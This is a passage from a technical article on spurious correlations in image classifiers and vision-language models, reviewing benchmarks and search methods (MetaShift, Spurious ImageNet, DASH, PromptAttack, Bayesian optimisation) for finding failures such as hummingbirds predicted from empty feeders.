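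Classifiers seem to learn much from the exceptions. In another experiment, Liang and Zou recorded how the loss on dozens of cat and dog sets changed after every training step, and used regression to attribute the change to the photographs in that step. Training on indoor cats made the classifier worse at indoor dogs, and the reverse, presumably because it had to give opposite answers for the same rooms. Yet training on indoor dogs, such as dogs on sheets, improved the classifier more on a set of mostly outdoor dogs than training on outdoor dogs with trucks did. Dogs with frisbees contributed almost nothing, and the classifier still got 96.6% of them right when Liang and Zou left them out of training. They suggest, cautiously, that conflicting examples force a model to learn features that carry over to new scenes.

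### Wrong labels and missing combinations

All of these numbers depend on the tags. Zaigrajew, Baniecki and colleagues (2026) considered MetaShift for *SWORDBENCH*, a benchmark for methods that edit a vision model's internal representation of an image, but excluded it. They checked the cat and dog photographs by hand and found many in which the animal, the accompanying object, or both were missing. They print four examples but give no error rate, and they didn't check the other 408 classes.

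Liang and Zou had expected some noise in the tags. They argue that it makes the task more realistic, because nobody collects dog photographs that are 100% indoors. This is a fair answer when the noise concerns the context of a training photograph. It doesn't help when a test photograph has the wrong animal on its label. If a share $e$ of the test labels name the wrong animal, and the classifier is truly right with probability $a$ whether or not the label is wrong, its measured accuracy is

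$$a(1-e) + (1-a)e .$$

If 10% of the labels are wrong, a perfect classifier scores 90%, and one that is right 95% of the time scores 86%. Without knowing how many of the shelf photographs are mislabeled, we can't tell how many of the failures near shelves are real. Wrong labels could not explain why dogs do so much worse than cats if they were spread evenly over both animals, but they may not be. The tags also list every object, so a photograph of a cat next to a dog qualifies for both classes unless someone removes it.

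The bench-and-bike version also has no test photographs of dogs on sofas or cats with bikes, the combinations on which a context shortcut would cause the most errors. The shelf stands in for them, showing how the classifier behaves in a third place that happens to resemble one of the training contexts.

### A full grid of generated pictures

A generator can fill all of these gaps with as many pictures as the tester wants. For a classifier trained on the bench-and-bike version, a sensible grid would cross two animals with eight contexts and four styles, giving 64 kinds of picture. The contexts could be sofas and beds (seen in training with cats), benches and bikes (seen with dogs), shelves, a beach and snow (seen with neither), and a plain grey wall. The styles could be a photograph, a pencil sketch, an oil painting and embroidery. With 200 pictures of each kind, the test would have 12,800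 pictures, compared with 460 real ones in the shelf test.

Some cells require more generated images than others. If a CLIP filter keeps only a third of the embroidery images, as it did for ImageNet\*, a tester has to generate about 600 embroidered dogs on sofas to end up with 200. Real photographs exist for the shelf cells, so the tester can also compare the classifier's failure rates on real and generated shelf pictures before trusting the results from cells that have no real counterpart.

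The failure rates would then resemble one of the columns below, or a mixture of them. The numbers are invented percentages and cover only two contexts and two styles.

| Pictures | Classifier relies on context | Classifier relies on style | Classifier relies on neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog, sofa, photograph | 30 | 3 | 5 |
| Dog, bike, photograph | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Cat, sofa, photograph | 2 | 4 | 6 |
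| Cat, bike, photograph | 25 | 3 | 5 |
| Dog, sofa, sketch | 32 | 34 | 6 |
| Dog, bike, sketch | 4 | 35 | 5 |
| Cat, sofa, sketch | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| Cat, bike, sketch | 27 | 1 | 6 |

Sofas make the classifier more likely to misclassify dogs and less likely to misclassify cats, while bikes do the opposite. This reversal indicates a context shortcut. A high failure rate for dogs on sofas would not be enough to show one by itself, because sofas might hide part of the animal.

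Two quantities make this precise. For a given context and style, let $d_{\text{dog}}$ be the share of dog pictures that the classifier labels "dog", and $d_{\text{cat}}$ the share of cat pictures that it labels "dog". Then define

$$\text{lean} = \frac{d_{\text{dog}} + d_{\text{cat}}}{2} - \frac{1}{2}, \qquad \text{separation} = d_{\text{dog}} - d_{\text{cat}} .$$

The lean is zero when the classifier gives both answers equally often, positive when it favours "dog" and negative when it favours "cat". The separation is 1 when it tells the animals apart perfectly and 0 when it can't tell them apart at all. With equal numbers of dogs and cats, accuracy is $(1+\text{separation})/2$. In the context column, the classifier's lean is −0.14 on photographs with sofas and +0.11 on photographs with bikes, but its separation is nearly the same (0.68 and 0.72). The context changes which answer the classifier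 favours but has little effect on how well it tells the animals apart.

The real shelf results fit this scheme. The ResNet-50 of Yazdan Parast and colleagues had a lean of about −0.13 and a separation of 0.55 before retraining. Afterwards, the lean was close to zero and the separation was still 0.55.

In the style column, the classifier's lean towards "cat" or "dog" depends on the style and stays the same across contexts, such as sofa and bike. Sketches push it towards "cat" in every context, which could happen if the training data had more drawings of cats than of dogs. Embroidery might instead cause more errors on both animals, with less separation and no lean. Thread hides the texture of fur, so a classifier that relies on fur loses one of its core features. Such errors would be a weakness, but they would not mean that the classifier associates embroidery with either label.

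A flat column rules out only the contexts and styles in the grid as causes of error. The remaining errors may depend on the breed, the pose or the quality of the picture, so the tester has to look at the failed pictures to find the cause. Crossing all the contexts with all the styles is worthwhile because some dependencies can appear only in combination. For example, a classifier may recognize a dog on a sofa in a photograph that shows enough of the muzzle and fur, but mistake it for a cat in a sketch of the same scene.

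With 64 cells, the tester also needs a rule for choosing which ones to investigate. *LADDER* (Ghosh, Syed and colleagues, 2024), which includes the MetaShift cats and dogs in its experiments on finding classifier errors, flags a subset of a class when its error rate is at least 10% above that of the whole class. Suppose this means ten percentage points and the true failure rate is 5% in every cell. With 25 pictures per cell, about the size of the smallest MetaShift sets, the rule would flag around two of the 64 cells by chance alone. With 200 pictures per cell, this would practically never happen.

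### Cues on the animal itself

The grid varies everything except the animal. *Zero-shot Model Diagnosis* (2023) describes the complementary test, in which a program edits the animal and measures how much each edit changes the classifier's answer. The classifier was a ResNet-50 that the researchers had trained on close-up photographs of cat and dog faces.

The pictures come from StyleGAN2-ADA, an older type of generator than diffusion models, trained on animal faces. It turns a list of numbers, the style vector, into a face in a single pass, and changing some of these numbers changes features such as eye colour. The user types in attributes such as "green eyes". CLIP converts a neutral phrase into a vector, once with the attribute and once without it, and the program looks for the style numbers that move the picture in the direction of the difference between the two vectors. It then adjusts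 the strength of the edit to push the classifier towards the other animal. Penalties discourage changes to the picture's overall structure and to the kind of animal it shows. The score for an attribute is the average change in the classifier's confidence at the most damaging strength found.

Green eyes and vertical pupils stood out far more than the other attributes. Giving a cat a dog's round pupils shifted the classifier's answer towards "dog".

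A classifier can reasonably rely on vertical pupils, since cats have them and dogs don't, but the cue is fragile because a cat's pupils become round in dim light. Green eyes are harder to label as core or spurious. They are part of the animal, like a core feature, but they also resemble a spurious feature because a dog with green eyes is still a dog. A dataset with many dogs on sofas and cats on lawns wouldn't make a classifier any less likely to use green eyes.

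The strength of the finding depends on whether the edited cats were still cats and the edited dogs still dogs. Participants in a user study could not tell the edited pictures from real ones (51% correct), and in 88% to 90% of answers they agreed that an edited animal had kept its class. In about one answer in ten they did not agree, and for those pictures a change in the classifier's answer may have been correct.

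The researchers checked the method on human faces by planting correlations in the training data. For example, they trained a classifier of perceived age on images in which almost all the young people had a fringe and almost all the older people did not, and the fringe received the highest score. A second generator, trained on labelled attributes, gave a similar result for the fringe but lower scores for everything else. Some of the method's smaller scores may therefore come from edits that change more than the intended attribute.

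The scores are also relative. They rank only the attributes that the user typed in, which did not include a sofa, and the pictures show little except a face. The result therefore doesn't show whether a classifier trained on whole photographs would rely on the pupils or the furniture.

StylEx, an earlier method introduced by Lang, Gandelsman and colleagues in *Explaining in Style* (2021), does not need a typed list of attributes. According to *Zero-shot Model Diagnosis*, it trains a generator together with the classifier under study, and people then work out what the generator's adjustable numbers control and name them. This can reveal an attribute that nobody would have typed, but each new classifier requires a new generator.

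### Planted words and swapped backgrounds

Planting a cue also lets researchers compare models. Zaigrajew and colleagues trained small classifiers on the fixed features of three large vision models, with ten labels that included "cat" and "husky". They printed the name of the correct class in transparent letters across training pictures to make the classifiers sensitive to such text. Then they printed "husky" across 50 pictures of cats. Accuracy fell by 42 points with features from CLIP and by 16 points with features from SigLIP, both of which were trained on images with text. It did not fall with features from DINOv2, which was trained on images alone.

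The cats and the training text were the same in every case, but the features differed in whether they contained information about written words. The researchers suspect that DINOv2 never learned to use text as a hint. Its immunity is specific to this cue, and there is no reason to expect the same immunity to a lawn, which a model can learn to recognise without encoding written words.

The Spawrious dataset uses backgrounds as the spurious cue instead, and all of its images are generated. The labels are dog breeds, which swap backgrounds between training and testing. For example, the training images might show corgis in snow and dachshunds on a beach, and the test images the reverse. The task is harder with breeds than with dogs and cats because the core features that separate two breeds are subtler, which makes a classifier more likely to use the background as a shortcut.

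As with the two pasted sets of ImageNet-9, flaws in the pictures appear in both sets being compared, so they would not by themselves create a gap. But a result on Spawrious describes a classifier trained on generated dogs, and one trained on photographs might behave differently.

Cazenavette, Torralba and Sitzmann (2025), in *Dataset Distillation for Pre-Trained Self-Supervised Vision Models*, used Spawrious and Waterbirds to make a classifier's dependence visible. They compress a whole dataset into one synthetic picture per label. The vision model stays fixed, with a simple linear classifier $W$ on top of it, and an optimisation procedure adjusts the pixels of the synthetic pictures until they would change $W$ in the same direction as the real data do. The quantity to minimise is

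$$1 - \cos\left(\frac{\partial \ell_{\text{real}}}{\partial W},\; \frac{\partial \ell_{\text{syn}}}{\partial W}\right),$$

where $\ell_{\text{real}}$ and $\ell_{\text{syn}}$ are the losses on the real and the synthetic pictures.

On ImageNet, one such picture per class was enough to train a classifier on DINOv2 features to 75% accuracy, compared with 83% for the full 1.3 million photographs. The synthetic pictures therefore contain most of what that classifier learns from the photographs. For a dataset like Spawrious, a synthetic "corgi" that consisted mainly of snow would suggest that the features favour the background. Cazenavette and colleagues report that their distilled datasets can predict whether a vision model is sensitive to such spurious correlations.

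## What does a classifier predict when the labelled object is absent?

Changing the scene around a dog tests whether a classifier can recognise the dog without its usual surroundings. The converse test removes the dog and keeps the surroundings. If the classifier predicts "dog" as confidently for an empty lawn as for a dog on a lawn, the lawn alone is enough to produce that prediction.

To get a scene without the labelled animal, a tester can generate one from a prompt, paint over the animal in a photograph, or look for photographs that never contained one. Painting over the animal gives the closest comparison, but it can leave a shadow, a leash or an animal-shaped patch of smoother grass. Blacking the animal out is worse, because the silhouette still shows its shape. Photographs that never contained the animal have none of these traces, but someone has to check the background for small animals.

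### Forced answers

A dog-versus-cat classifier has no way to answer "neither". It computes one score for each label, $z_{\text{dog}}$ and $z_{\text{cat}}$, and converts them into a confidence:

$$p_{\text{dog}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(z_{\text{dog}}-z_{\text{cat}})}}, \qquad p_{\text{cat}} = 1 - p_{\text{dog}} .$$

The classifier's confidence depends only on the difference between the scores. Scores of 11 for "dog" and 8 for "cat" give 95% confidence in "dog", and so do scores of −8 and −11. High confidence in "dog" may therefore reflect a lot of evidence for a dog, or hardly any for either animal.

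In a dog-versus-cat test, neither label is correct for an empty room, so a confident "cat" isn't an error. It can show that the classifier associates the room with cats, but only in comparison with other empty scenes. Suppose the classifier labels 90% of empty living rooms "cat". If it also labels 90% of empty lawns and plain grey walls "cat", that is its default answer when there is no animal. If it labels only 20% of the lawns "cat", it associates living rooms with cats. For a grid with eight contexts and four styles, this comparison adds 32 kinds of picture, one empty scene for each combination.

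A classifier with this association may still classify every real dog correctly. Suppose a living room lowers the dog score relative to the cat score by 3, and a dog raises it by 6. The empty room then gets 95% for "cat", and a dog in the same room gets 95% for "dog". Testing on the empty room measures how strongly the scene affects the scores, but not how strongly an animal would counteract it. The example also assumes that the two effects add up, and they may not. The training photographs all contained an animal, so an empty room is itself a distribution shift, and the classifier may respond differently to a sofa when there is a dog on it.

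A forced choice among ImageNet's 1,000 labels is more informative, because a classifier that did not associate bird feeders with hummingbirds would be very unlikely to repeatedly pick "hummingbird" for empty feeders. The picture may also show another object on the list, in which case that object's label is correct.

Khurshudov (2015) describes an early, informal test in *Suddenly, a leopard print sofa appears…*. He gave a photograph of a leopard-print sofa to CaffeNet, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet. The network predicted class 290, "jaguar" in ImageNet's usual numbering, although ImageNet also has a label for sofas. Several commercial services failed too, at least after he turned the picture on its side.

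Khurshudov suspected that such networks recognise big cats by counting spots, which look much the same whatever the animal's pose. Spots are a core feature of a leopard, so the leopard-print sofa is not quite the same case as an empty lawn, which contains only background. The sofa result suggests that one real property of the animal can be enough for a network to predict it, even without a head or legs, though a single photograph can't show how often this happens.

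### Bird feeders without hummingbirds

Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues ran this kind of test on a large scale in *Spurious Features Everywhere* (2023). They call a spurious feature harmful if it is enough to make a classifier predict the class when the object is absent.

To find candidates, they used a ResNet-50 trained to withstand small, deliberate changes to the pixels. Maximising a score in such a network tends to produce a recognisable picture, whereas in an ordinary network it produces meaningless noise. The last layer of the network multiplies 2,048 features by weights for each class and adds up the results. For the training photographs of one class, the researchers used principal component analysis to find the directions in which these weighted features vary most. The score of class $k$ for an image $x$ then splits exactly into one contribution per direction, plus a constant:

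$$f_k(x) = \text{constant} + \sum_l \alpha_l(x) .$$

For "hummingbird", one of these contributions is large when the photograph shows a feeder. About 15% of the hummingbird training photographs show a feeder, and another 15% show part of one.

For each of the 128 directions with the most variation, a program started from a plain grey image and changed it to increase $\alpha_l$. It kept the ten directions whose images the network assigned most confidently to the class. A person then looked at each image, along with the five training photographs that had the largest $\alpha_l$ and heat maps of the regions responsible. If these consistently showed something other than the object, the person marked the direction as a spurious feature. Going through all 1,000 classes took about 13 hours. After a second person checked the results, 322 features in 230 classes remained.

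The researchers then sorted the nine million photographs of OpenImages, a public collection, by $\alpha_l$. For each of 100 features, they chose 75 photographs that two people judged to contain the feature but not the object. The resulting dataset, Spurious ImageNet, has feeders and red flowers for "hummingbird", graffiti for "freight car", and plants for "koala". The paper also shows bees on a feeder, which four classifiers labelled "hummingbird". ImageNet has a label for bees, so these are real errors.

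The appendix to *Spurious Features Everywhere* gives failure rates for some classes. ConvNeXt-L, which classifies 87% of ordinary ImageNet photographs correctly, labelled 71% of the handwriting pictures "quill" (a caption gives 76%), although none showed a quill. It did worse on "puck", giving that label to all 75 ice-hockey photographs. The puck in the training photographs is often tiny or not visible, so the players and the edge of the rink are better evidence for the label than the puck is.

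These rates don't show how often an ordinary photograph of a feeder would cause an error, because a photograph entered the dataset only if at least two of four classifiers had predicted the missing object. The researchers also ran a small check without this filter, using ten photographs each of feeders, canal-side buildings and American flags. The ResNet-50 they had used to find the features labelled six of the feeders "hummingbird", eight of the buildings "gondola" and seven of the flags "flagpole". It was therefore wrong on 21 of the 30, but it is right on only 57% of ordinary ImageNet photographs, and more accurate networks may do better. When the researchers deleted the positive contributions of the marked directions from the class scores, the 21 errors fell to 7, which is good evidence that those directions had caused most of them.

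The paper's main score is the area under the curve (AUC). It is the probability that the classifier gives the class a higher confidence for a randomly chosen photograph with the object than for a randomly chosen one without it. A perfect score is 1, and guessing gives 0.5. ConvNeXt-L averaged 0.80 over the 100 classes when trained on ImageNet alone, and 0.91 when first trained on ImageNet-21k, a larger collection in which feeders and flags have their own labels.

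A classifier can have a high AUC and still fail often, because AUC depends only on how its confidences are ranked. A classifier that gives "hummingbird" 99% for every hummingbird and 90% for every empty feeder has a perfect AUC, but it mislabels every feeder. ConvNeXt-L's AUC of 0.93 for "quill" therefore doesn't show how often it failed. An AUC below 0.5 is easier to interpret. The ResNet-50 scored 0.28 for "flagpole", so it was usually more confident of a flagpole when the photograph showed a flag without a flagpole than when a flagpole was present.

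### Generated pictures without the object

Such photographs take time to find and don't mislead every classifier. MaungMaung, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models for Class-wise Spurious Feature Generation*, trained Stable Diffusion to produce more of them. For each of six classes, they picked six Spurious ImageNet photographs that had misled all four of their classifiers. They fine-tuned the generator on these with DreamBooth, a method that ties a made-up word to a handful of pictures. They also trained the part of the generator that encodes the prompt, and added a loss term based on features from a robust network.

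They then generated 75 pictures per class, without selecting the best ones. The table shows the percentage of pictures for which each classifier named the missing object. The averages over the six classes are calculated from the published rates.

| Classifier | Hummingbird, real photographs | Hummingbird, generated | Six classes, real photographs | Six classes, generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, older weights | 60 | 91 | 65 | 86 |
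| ResNet-50, newer weights | 37 | 60 | 69 | 83 |
| ResNet-50, robust | 93 | 100 | 84 | 91 |
| ViT-B | 33 | 98 | 58 | 92 |

The generated pictures misled each classifier more often than the real photographs did, except for "flagpole", because the real photographs for that label already misled the classifiers 95% to 100% of the time. The paper doesn't give the share of pictures that misled all four classifiers at once, but the separate rates limit what it can be. For "hummingbird", the share is between about 49% and 60% of the generated pictures and at most 33% of the real photographs.

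However, the comparison favours the generated pictures because the same four classifiers chose the reference photographs and scored the results. The generator was therefore trained on examples already known to mislead them. A fair test of transfer would need a classifier that wasn't used in the selection. The new loss term also contributed little. Average rates rose from 69% with plain DreamBooth to 91% when the text encoder was trained as well. Adding the new term gave 84%, 88% or 94%, depending on its weight.

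Changing the background often stopped classifiers from predicting "hummingbird". MaungMaung and colleagues generated the misleading flower on a beach, on Mount Fuji, in a garden and in a market. At most one classifier predicted "hummingbird" when the new scene was clearly visible, but all of them did when the background was blurred. Changing a red flower's colour also changed the prediction, and a backpack in the style of the flower did not have the same effect as the flower itself. The "hummingbird" prediction therefore seems to depend on a combination of colour, shape and setting.

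### Models that can answer "no"

The forced answer is not a problem for a vision-language model, because it can answer "no" to the question "Can you see a leopard in this image?" If there is no leopard, "yes" is an error.

Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein (2025), in *DASH*, built an automatic search for such errors in real photographs. It works in four steps:

1. A language model writes 50 descriptions of scenes that might suggest the object but don't contain it.
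2. In one version of the search, these descriptions serve as queries. In the other, a diffusion model turns each of them into a picture, and an optimisation procedure adjusts the generator's inputs to make the vision-language model answer "yes" while an object detector finds nothing.
3. For each query, the program retrieves 20 similar pictures from ReLAION-5B, a collection of billions of web images. It keeps those for which the model answers "yes" and the detector's confidence in the object is at most 0.1.
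4. For each picture it keeps, the program retrieves 50 more that resemble it, applies the same two checks, and groups the remaining pictures into clusters.

The quantity to minimise in the second step is

$$-\log p_{\text{model}}(\text{yes}\mid x) \;-\; \log\big(1 - p_{\text{detector}}(\text{object}\mid x)\big) .$$

Without the second term, the easiest way to get a "yes" would be to draw the object.

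For 380 objects and three models, the search found about 950,000 images in more than 19,000 clusters. PaliGemma, one of the models, detected a ptarmigan (a mountain bird) in many pictures of mountainsides without birds. It also detected leopards in pictures of plain beads, and the researchers point out that leopard-patterned beads exist. The same wrong answer across a cluster of dozens of similar pictures suggests a learned association, whereas a single wrong answer could be an accident.

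Some of the pictures may have contained the object. When people checked ten pictures for each object from the PaliGemma search, 5.2% contained it and 7.8% were unclear. Other models also made the same error on some of the pictures. On average, one model answered "yes" for 60% of the pictures that the original models had got wrong, and Llama 3.2-VL did so for 11%.

Augustin and colleagues turned some of the pictures into a benchmark, DASH-B, with hand-checked photographs for 70 objects. Half of the photographs contain the object and half don't.

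| Model | Correct "no", object absent | Correct "yes", object present |
|---|---|---|
| PaliGemma-2-3B | 40.9% | 96.8% |
| InternVL2.5-78B | 50.3% | 97.8% |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 60.2% | 90.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 77.0% | 95.7% |

The photographs without the object are hard cases, since each had already misled two other models. On POPE, an older benchmark of everyday photographs, PaliGemma-2-3B correctly answered "no" 97.3% of the time. These models are also no longer recent, but *MissingBench-Verified* (2026) reports that newer ones often answer that a part edited out of an object is present, even after a simulated perfect detector has confirmed that it is missing.

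### Passing one test and failing the other

Suppose a dog detector gives points for a dog and for a lawn, and answers "dog" when the total reaches 4.

| Detector | Points for a dog | Points for a lawn | Dog on a lawn | Dog on a sofa | Empty lawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 2 | dog | no dog (wrong) | no dog |
| B | 5 | 5 | dog | dog | dog (wrong) |
| C | 5 | 2 | dog | dog | no dog |

All three detectors correctly classify dogs on lawns. Detector A needs both the dog and the lawn, so it misses a dog in a different scene but correctly reports no dog when the lawn is empty. Detector B needs only one of them, so it finds the dog in a different scene but also reports a dog on an empty lawn. Lowering the threshold to 3 would fix A, but no threshold would fix B, because it gives a lawn as many points as a dog.

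Real models can fail both tests. *SpurLens* (Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues, 2025) sorted photographs by whether they contained an object and whether they contained a cue that usually accompanies it. Llama 3.2 recognised 96% of fire hydrants in street scenes and 83% in unusual places such as a warehouse. When no hydrant was present, it reported a hydrant seven times as often in street scenes as in other images. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on COCO objects fell from 88.0% with the cue to 67.6% without it, and it falsely reported absent objects 26 times as often with the cue as without it.

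Such ratios are large partly because false reports are rare without the cue. An increase from 0.1% to 2.6% is also 26-fold. For each object, Hosseini and colleagues tried up to 32 cues and reported the one with the largest effect, so the figures describe the worst cue they found, not a typical one.

To run both tests on the same picture, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DO-Bench*, generated 124 scenes, each with one object that doesn't belong there, then used an image editor to remove an object that does. When asked about the out-of-place object, GPT-5.2 said it was present 80.5% of the time, and 97.6% of all its "yes" answers were correct. Gemini 3 Flash said it was present 92.5% of the time, and 90.5% of all its "yes" answers were correct. Gemini missed fewer of the out-of-place objects, but a larger share of its "yes" answers were about absent objects.

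These scores don't measure the effect of the scene alone, because they mix neutral questions with ones that begin by claiming there is no object in the image, which pushes the answer towards "no". The editing could also have left traces that made the missing object seem present. Wang and colleagues measured visible traces around each removed object and found no significant link with false reports in any of the ten open models they checked. This doesn't rule out subtler signs that something is missing.

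## How are failures found that nobody has guessed?

A grid of prompts can only reveal failures in the contexts it includes. If a classifier mistakes dogs in swimming pools for cats, a grid of sofas, beds, benches and bikes won't reveal the failure. Nobody can list every context, so researchers have built searches that start from the classifier's errors or internal signals, or that cover far more combinations than a person would write down.

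### Working back from errors

Wiles, Albuquerque and Gowal (2022), in *Discovering Bugs in Vision Models using Off-the-shelf Image Generation and Captioning*, began with no context at all. They used Imagen, a text-to-image generator, and Flamingo, a model that can write captions, to test a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. The search has five steps:

1. Imagen generates pictures from the label alone, with a prompt such as "a realistic photograph of a fly (insect)". The share that the classifier gets wrong is the baseline failure rate.
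2. The program collects the errors, sorts them by the wrong label, and groups pictures that have similar features in a pretrained network. This step is optional, but it saves computing time.
3. Flamingo describes the pictures in each group in short sentences, and the program combines the sentences that best fit the whole group. One caption for misclassified flies mentions a blurred green background and a yellow flower under the fly.
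4. Imagen generates new pictures from the caption. The program keeps the caption if the classifier fails on these more often than on the baseline pictures.
5. The program shortens the caption. It tests each sentence separately, then drops adjectives from the best one, so "it is on a yellow flower" becomes "it is on a flower".

The fourth step is the important one. Most of the misclassified flies might have a green background simply because most flies do, so a caption is only a hypothesis until the program has tested it on new pictures. For a classifier $f$, a label $y$ and a caption $z$, a discovered failure has to satisfy

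$$P\big(f(x)\neq y \mid z, y\big) \;>\; P\big(f(x)\neq y \mid y\big),$$

where $x$ is a picture generated from the label and the caption on the left, and from the label alone on the right. A second version of the inequality counts only errors towards one particular wrong label.

The table gives the results for three labels. "All failures" counts pictures for which the correct label wasn't among the classifier's top three.

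| Prompt | All failures | Confusion with one wrong label | Pictures generated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persian cat | 0.11% | snow leopard, 0.00022% | 9.1 million |
| Persian cat, green background | 0.64% | snow leopard, 0.0032% | 625,000 |
| Fly | 0.48% | bee, 0.0014% | 1.4 million |
| Fly on a flower | 4.11% | bee, 0.72% | 2,800 |
| Crayfish | 0.93% | chain-link fence, 0.00047% | 4.3 million |
| Crayfish in a net | 6.31% | chain-link fence, 1.73% | 1,200 |

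The ratios are much more striking than the rates. A green background makes a cat 14 times as likely to be confused with a snow leopard, but this still happens to only about one cat in 31,000. Flies on flowers are 497 times as likely to be confused with bees, and crayfish in nets are 3,721 times as likely to be confused with fences, mostly because the baselines are so close to zero. A developer might reasonably want to fix the 4% failure rate on flies and the 6% rate on crayfish, but probably not the confusion with snow leopards.

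The baselines are low partly because the generated pictures are easy to classify. On ImageNet's own test photographs of Persian cats, flies and crayfish, the failure rates are 16%, 8% and 18%. Wiles and colleagues suggest that Imagen generates unusually typical examples. The rates in the table therefore don't estimate how often the classifier would fail on real photographs of these scenes.

Chance is not a plausible explanation for the ratios. The researchers kept generating pictures until 20 showed the chosen confusion. With 20 errors on each side of the comparison, a 95% interval for the ratio extends by a factor of about 1.9 in either direction. The true value of the 14-fold increase could therefore be anywhere from 8-fold to 27-fold, but it is very unlikely that there was no increase.

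The search was only partly open-ended, because the researchers chose which misclassification to investigate. Of the baseline failures on Persian cats, 87.3% were "lynx", but they picked "snow leopard", which was rare. A scene they guessed themselves also produced that error more often than the search did. The classifier labelled Persian cats walking in snow as snow leopards 0.016% of the time, five times the rate for a green background. The overall failure rate was 8.15%.

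The search probably missed the snow because Imagen seldom draws a Persian cat in snow unless the prompt mentions it. If it did so for one cat in 1,000, the 9.1 million baseline pictures would include about 9,100 cats in snow, and the classifier would label only one or two of them "snow leopard". Starting from the label alone therefore favours scenes the generator often draws, and can miss the unusual scenes where shortcuts do most damage.

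Some rates were much higher among 36 further pairs of labels, counting only the classifier's top answer. The classifier labelled jeeps parked in snow as snowplows 17.86% of the time, compared with 0.30% at baseline. It labelled lighthouses on a small island at the horizon as submarines 12.5% of the time. Many of the rates equal five errors divided by a small number of pictures (5 out of 28 is 17.86%). If that is how they arose, the true rate for jeeps in snow could be from about 6% to 37%.

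Two vision transformers, a newer kind of network, also mistook flies for bees more often when the flies were on flowers, but at rates of only 0.023% and 0.0027%. The researchers repeated some of the tests with other generators and with real photographs.

A second search, designed to find failures faster, started from captions of ImageNet-A, a collection of 7,500 photographs that classifiers tend to get wrong. It produced 12,332 generated pictures that a ResNet-50 misclassified. A second ResNet-50, trained the same way from a different random starting point, misclassified 78% of them, so most of these failures were not specific to one training run.

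To be found this way, a failure must also be describable in words. The classifier labelled one crayfish picture "chain-link fence" for a reason that the researchers could easily see but found hard to describe in a short caption. Flamingo's caption included only details such as the animal's colour and its two antennae, so new pictures generated from it would be unlikely to reproduce the error.

### Testing combinations

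Generating nine million pictures to study one confusion takes a lot of computation. Testing a written list of contexts may take less, and a long enough list can include combinations that nobody would think of testing. Metzen, Hutmacher and colleagues (2023) use this approach in *Identification of Systematic Errors of Image Classifiers on Rare Subgroups*, and call their version PromptAttack. An expert lists a few attributes with several values each, and a template turns each combination into a prompt. For minivans, the attributes were viewpoint, size, colour, weather and background, which gave 18,720 combinations.

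Rare combinations appear much more often when the prompts name them. When the researchers generated 40,000 pictures of "a car" and had CLIP sort them into 100 combinations of colour, background and type of car, the rarest combination made up less than 0.01%. When the prompts named every combination equally often, each made up at least 0.5%.

To avoid testing all 18,720 combinations, PromptAttack uses combinatorial testing, a method from software engineering. It selects a small set of combinations that includes every possible choice of values for any two attributes, or any three. With two coat colours, two places and two times of day there are eight combinations, but these four cover every pair:

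- a black dog on a lawn by day
- a white dog on a lawn at night
- a white dog on a sofa by day
- a black dog on a sofa at night

This set will reveal the classifier's failure if it fails on all dogs on sofas at night, but not if it fails only on white ones.

Metzen and colleagues selected 1,230 of the minivan combinations, which together covered every choice of three values, and generated 16 pictures of each. They ranked the combinations by the classifier's median confidence, so that a few pictures without a minivan would not decide the result.

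In the clearest failure, ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, labelled 300 of 1,000 pictures "snowplow" when they showed the rear of a small orange minivan in front of a snowy forest. When each change was made separately to a plain rear view, snow produced that label in 3% of pictures, and the small size, orange paint and forest each produced it in 0%. A test that varies one thing at a time would therefore have found almost nothing. The researchers suggest that snowplows are more often orange and more often photographed in snow, and that a rear view doesn't show that the plow is missing.

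However, covering all triples doesn't guarantee finding such a failure. This one involved five attributes, and the search tested only one in 15 complete combinations. If the classifier had failed only on that exact combination of five values, the search would most likely have missed it.

The failure also depended on the classifier. In a sample of 400 pictures, VGG16, an older convolutional network, labelled 25% of these minivans "snowplow", and ConvNeXt-B only 1%. The researchers then picked 16 web photographs that matched the description, and ConvNeXt-B labelled six of them "snowplow". Sixteen is a small sample, but the higher rate suggests that the photographs differed from the generated pictures in some way that the prompt doesn't capture.

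Metzen and colleagues tested the method on known failures by altering a CLIP-based classifier so that it tended to label cars of one colour, type and background "truck". They did this for 20 combinations. With at least 16 pictures per combination, the search ranked the planted combination close to the top. It did much better with Stable Diffusion 1.5 as the image generator than with two later versions, apparently because version 1.5 followed the prompts more closely.

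Le Coz, Ouertatani and colleagues (2024) found in *Efficient Exploration of Image Classifier Failures with Bayesian Optimization and Text-to-Image Models* that combinatorial testing was hardly better than choosing at random on another classifier. They made a dog detector from an ImageNet classifier by adding up its probabilities for all the dog breeds. The detector was more than 99% accurate on ImageNet photographs. They varied weather, location, time of day, coat colour and viewpoint, which gave 1,032 combinations after they removed impossible ones such as sunny nights. As a reference, they tested each combination with 50 usable pictures, which took about 200 hours in total on one graphics processor.

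They then tried to find the worst combinations with fewer tests by using Bayesian optimisation, a family of methods for searching when each measurement is expensive. The program tests ten combinations at random and fits a simple model that predicts accuracy from the attributes. It then tests the combination that the model considers most promising, in this case the one most likely to have a very low accuracy, and updates the model with the result. The researchers chose a model called Lasso, a linear regression that shrinks weak effects towards zero:

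$$\hat a(s) = b + \sum_j w_{j,\,s_j} .$$

Here $\hat a(s)$ is the predicted accuracy for combination $s$, $s_j$ is its value for attribute $j$ (such as "snowing" for weather), and $w_{j,\,s_j}$ is the estimated effect of that value.

This search found all 103 combinations in the worst 10% after testing about 40% of the total, though a figure caption gives about 300 combinations, or 29%. Testing 40% would take around 80 hours, compared with 200 for every combination. A random search would have found only about 40% of the 103 in that time.

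The linear model is fast because it generalizes from one setting to all the others. If rain lowers accuracy on beaches, the model predicts that it will in forests too. But it would do badly on the orange minivan, where each change has almost no effect by itself. Adding up the separate effects would predict almost no effect for the combination. Le Coz and colleagues acknowledge that their search might miss a combination that is difficult for different reasons from the rest.

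### Steering the generator with the classifier

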